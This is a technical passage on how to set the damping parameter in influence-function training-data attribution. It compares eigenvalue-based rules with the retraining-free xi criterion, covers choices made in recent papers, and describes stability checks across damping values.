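### Rules based on the spectrum

Setting $\lambda$ in proportion to the eigenvalues removes this dependence on scale. The most common such rule, which Grosse and colleagues used with EK-FAC, sets each layer's $\lambda$ to a tenth of that layer's mean eigenvalue.

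However, the mean depends on how many flat directions the matrix has. The earlier spectrum has 100 directions of curvature 1 and 400,000 of curvature $10^{-5}$. Its eigenvalues add up to 104, so their mean is 0.00026 and the rule gives $\lambda=0.000026$. A random projection to 4,096 dimensions roughly preserves the total but divides it among far fewer directions, which raises the mean to 0.025 and $\lambda$ to 0.0025. The same coefficient of 0.1 therefore gives almost 100 times as much damping after projection, although the large eigenvalues are still close to 1.

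Another option is to set $\lambda$ to an eigenvalue at a fixed quantile of the spectrum. Wang and colleagues tried the 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% quantiles of the empirical Fisher, and no single one worked well in all their settings. In the example spectrum, more than 99.9% of the directions are flat, so all five quantiles equal $10^{-5}$, and damping by that amount only halves the flat terms. If there are fewer training examples than dimensions, some eigenvalues are exactly zero, and a low quantile can give no damping.

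### A rule that avoids retraining

Wang and colleagues derived a rule from the way LDS changes with $\lambda$. Let $\sigma_j$ be the eigenvalues of the empirical Fisher and $q_j$ the query gradient's components along its eigenvectors, and define

$$t_k=\sum_j\frac{\sigma_j\,q_j^2}{(\sigma_j+\lambda)^k},\qquad \xi=\frac{t_2}{\sqrt{t_3\,t_1}} .$$

Up to a constant factor, $t_2$ is the variance of the predictions over random subsets. Let $c$ be the covariance between these predictions and the retrained models' outputs, also up to a constant factor. The version of LDS that uses Pearson's correlation is then proportional to $c/\sqrt{t_2}$. Raising $\lambda$ usually shrinks both $c$ and $\sqrt{t_2}$, and LDS rises as long as $c$ shrinks by a smaller percentage.

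The denominator $\sqrt{t_2}$ shrinks at the relative rate $t_3/t_2$. The rate for $c$ depends on the retrained models, but the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that it is at most $\sqrt{o\,t_3}/c$, where $o$ measures the size of the retraining effects. LDS therefore rises with $\lambda$ whenever $c$ is positive and $\sqrt{o\,t_3}/c<t_3/t_2$. Rearranging this gives

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{o\,t_1}}>\frac{t_2}{\sqrt{t_3\,t_1}}=\xi .$$

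Both sides lie between 0 and 1. The right side can be computed from the trained model alone, but the left side requires retraining, so Wang and colleagues replace the left side with 0.5. They compute $\xi$ for a set of queries at each candidate $\lambda$ and choose the candidate whose average $\xi$ is closest to 0.5.

For example, suppose the eigenvalues are 1, 0.01 and 0.0001, and the squared components of a single query gradient are 10, 1 and 0.1.

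| $\lambda$ | $t_1$ | $t_2$ | $t_3$ | $\xi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10.9 | 100.9 | 15,036 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 10.4 | 34.9 | 1,269 | 0.30 |
| 0.05 | 9.7 | 11.9 | 55.0 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 9.1 | 15.0 | 0.77 |

The rule gives $\lambda=0.05$. With this damping, the weight of the second direction falls from 100 to 17, and the weight of the third falls from 10,000 to 20.

$\xi$ measures how equal the damped weights $1/(\sigma_j+\lambda)$ are across directions. If each direction counts in proportion to its term in $t_1$, the mean weight is $t_2/t_1$ and the mean squared weight is $t_3/t_1$, so $\xi$ is the mean weight divided by the root-mean-square weight. It approaches 1 under strong damping, where all directions have nearly the same weight, and it is small when a few directions have far larger weights than the rest. At $\xi=0.5$, the standard deviation of the weights is about 1.7 times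 their mean. The rule therefore limits how unequal the weights can be. Multiplying $\lambda$ and all the eigenvalues by the same number leaves $\xi$ unchanged, so it makes no difference whether the matrix is a sum or an average.

Unlike the mean-eigenvalue rule, $\xi$ depends on the query. If the squared components in the example were 10, 0.1 and 0.001, less of the query gradient would lie in the flat directions, and $\xi$ would reach 0.5 at a damping strength of about 0.02 instead of 0.05. Averaging $\xi$ over queries gives a compromise between such values.

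The two rules can give very different damping strengths. For the spectrum with 900 directions of curvature 1 and 400,000 of curvature $10^{-5}$, and a query that resembles the training examples, a tenth of the mean eigenvalue is about 0.00023, while $\xi$ reaches 0.5 at about 0.0024. The correlation formula in the previous section gives a correlation of only 0.80 between the scores at these two values.

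### How far to trust the rule

The threshold of 0.5 has no theoretical basis. Wang and colleagues chose it because it worked in all their settings, and they report that 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well. In their experiments $\xi$ rose sharply around 0.5, so the exact threshold had little effect on $\lambda$. In the example with three eigenvalues, thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 give $\lambda$ values of about 0.032 and 0.064, which differ by only a factor of two.

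LDS must also rise with $\lambda$ while the inequality holds, but it may keep rising after the inequality fails. So if LDS has a single peak, the $\lambda$ at which the two sides become equal is only a lower limit on the best $\lambda$. If the left side is replaced with 0.5, that point is no longer guaranteed to be a lower limit.

More importantly, $\xi$ does not measure whether the flat directions help to predict retraining. In the three-eigenvalue example, the rule chooses $\lambda=0.05$ whether or not they do. If retraining affects the query only through the steep direction, the predictions at this $\lambda$ have a correlation of 0.87 with the outcomes. If the undamped formula is exactly right, the correlation is 0.25, and without damping it would be 1.

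The proof that LDS rises when $\lambda$ is near zero in effect excludes the second case. It assumes that the squared covariance between a subset's average gradient and the retrained model's output shrinks faster than the eigenvalue as directions get flatter. If the undamped formula were exact and the query resembled the training examples, the squared covariance would shrink only in proportion to the eigenvalue. The proof also assumes that the undamped scores already correlate positively with the results of retraining. These assumptions may be realistic for many networks, but they mean the theory can't settle whether damping is needed.

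The evidence for the rule is therefore mainly empirical. Wang and colleagues tested it in six combinations of dataset, model and projection, with both the empirical Fisher and TRAK. They report that it generally beat $\lambda=0$ and came close to the best LDS in many cases, but they show this in plots and give no numbers for the remaining gap. The experiments took about 10 hours on one A40 GPU, excluding retraining, so the rule takes little compute by the standards of the field.

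Using $\xi$ to choose the damping for EK-FAC would go beyond this evidence. The derivation uses the fact that the covariance of subset gradients is proportional to the empirical Fisher, which is also the matrix being inverted. EK-FAC usually approximates $G$ instead, so $t_2$ would no longer be the variance of the predictions. A user could still use $\xi$ to measure how unequal the weights are, but would have less reason to expect the best LDS where $\xi$ is near 0.5.

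### What papers from 2026 do

Some recent papers set $\lambda$ to a tenth of the mean eigenvalue, while others use fixed values. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* applies the mean-eigenvalue rule to each linear layer separately, and uses the same coefficient of 0.1 for LoGra. Its compression method makes $\lambda$ hard to change later. It divides each component of a training gradient by $\sqrt{\sigma_j+\lambda}$, then mixes the components and stores only their signs and one overall size per layer. The original components can't be recovered from this, so changing $\lambda$ requires recomputing all the stored gradients. For a language model with 32 billion parameters, recomputing them takes about 0.25 seconds per training example on one GPU, or nearly three days for a million examples.

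With *LoRIF*, by contrast, $\lambda$ enters only when a query arrives. Li and colleagues keep the $r$ leading eigenvectors $v_j$ of the summed gradient matrix, with eigenvalues $s_j$, and compute

$$\frac1\lambda\Big(g_q^\top g_m-\sum_{j=1}^{r}\frac{s_j}{s_j+\lambda}\,(v_j^\top g_q)(v_j^\top g_m)\Big).$$

Trying another $\lambda$ only changes $1/\lambda$ and $s_j/(s_j+\lambda)$. But every direction outside the leading $r$ gets the weight $1/\lambda$, as if its curvature were zero. If a dropped direction has an eigenvalue of 100 and $\lambda$ is 1, its weight is 1 when it should be about 0.01. A sensible $\lambda$ for such a method is therefore not much smaller than the largest dropped eigenvalue. In Li and colleagues' tests on GPT-2, the method's LDS was close to the full matrix's even when $r$ was far smaller than the number of dimensions, so the problem was probably mild there.

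Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, also set the damping strength to a tenth of each layer's mean eigenvalue. They trained five language models of about 67 million parameters on Wikipedia text and looked for sentences that help a model learn a grammatical phenomenon without containing it. For each of 15 phenomena, they removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that didn't contain it and retrained the models. This always lowered accuracy on the phenomenon more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency did. The median difference was about 12 percentage points.

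This is good evidence that the mean-eigenvalue rule can produce useful rankings, but it doesn't show that a tenth is the best coefficient. Testing another coefficient the same way would take 150 more training runs, half of them for new control groups, because both the influential sentences and their matched controls would change.

*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* uses fixed values of $\lambda$. For its neural networks, $\lambda$ is 0.01 for predicting the effect of removing a group of examples and 0.5 for selecting a small training set for MNIST or FashionMNIST. Both tasks use fully connected networks with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units and an EK-FAC approximation of $G$, so the fiftyfold difference doesn't come from the architecture or the curvature matrix. Stronger damping is plausible for selection because replacing most of a training set moves the parameters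 much further than removing one group.

### Checks that need no retraining

Users who invert $H+\lambda I$ should first estimate the most negative eigenvalue of $H$. The Lanczos method can do this using products of $H$ with vectors. Power iteration is simpler and has two stages. The first estimates the largest eigenvalue, $\sigma_{\max}$. The second repeatedly multiplies a random vector by $\sigma_{\max}I-H$, rescaling it to unit length each time. Each eigenvalue $\sigma$ of $H$ becomes $\sigma_{\max}-\sigma$ in this matrix, so the largest one belongs to the eigenvector of $H$ with the most negative eigenvalue, and the random vector gradually turns towards that eigenvector. The estimate is $v^\top Hv$, where $v$ is the final vector.

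This can be slow. If the largest eigenvalue is 1, the most negative is −0.01 and the rest are near zero, each step shrinks the unwanted components by only about 1% relative to the wanted one, so shrinking them tenfold takes about 230 steps. Lanczos usually needs far fewer steps.

Apart from rounding errors, both methods can only underestimate how negative the eigenvalue is, because $v^\top Hv$ is at least the smallest eigenvalue for every unit vector $v$. Stopping early is therefore unsafe if $\lambda$ is only slightly larger than the estimated magnitude. However, computing $H$ on a sample of the training data tends to make the smallest eigenvalue look more negative than it is. A $\lambda$ of ten times the estimated magnitude leaves room for moderate errors. If this much damping would suppress most of the useful directions, $G$ is probably a better choice than $H$, and it doesn't require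 this check.

The second check is to recompute the top examples at several values of $\lambda$. A reasonable range includes the values given by the rules above: a tenth of the mean eigenvalue, the $\lambda$ at which $\xi$ is 0.5 and, for models trained by gradient descent, $1/(\eta K)$. If these values are close together, the range should extend at least tenfold beyond them in each direction. An iterative solver must run for enough steps to converge at the smallest $\lambda$.

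This check adds little computation when most of the compute goes to the training gradients. The user computes the inverse Hessian-vector product for one query at, say, five damping strengths and treats the results as five queries. One pass over the training data then gives all five sets of scores. If the stored gradients are scaled with a particular $\lambda$ and compressed, as in the one-bit method, the user has to run the check before building the store, perhaps on a random sample of the training data.

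The user can then report how many examples each pair of lists shares. Dai and colleagues made this kind of comparison between the empirical Fisher and the Fisher matrix with labels sampled from the model, rather than between damping strengths. On a sample of 500,000 sentences, the two rankings for one phenomenon had a Spearman correlation of 0.998 and shared 97% of their top 60,000 sentences. Two unrelated rankings would have shared about 12%, since 60,000 is 12% of the sample. For top-ten lists from the same sample, the expected overlap by chance would be practically zero. Lists of 60,000 can agree well even if their first ten sentences differ, so the length of the list should match the claim the user wants to make.

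If eight of the top ten examples appear at every $\lambda$ in the range, the user can report those eight with some confidence that they don't depend on the damping. If only two do, the user should say that the other eight depend on the choice of $\lambda$, which the data didn't determine. High overlap doesn't show that the ranking is right. At large $\lambda$, all the lists approach the ranking by dot products, so a range that covers only strong damping will always look stable.
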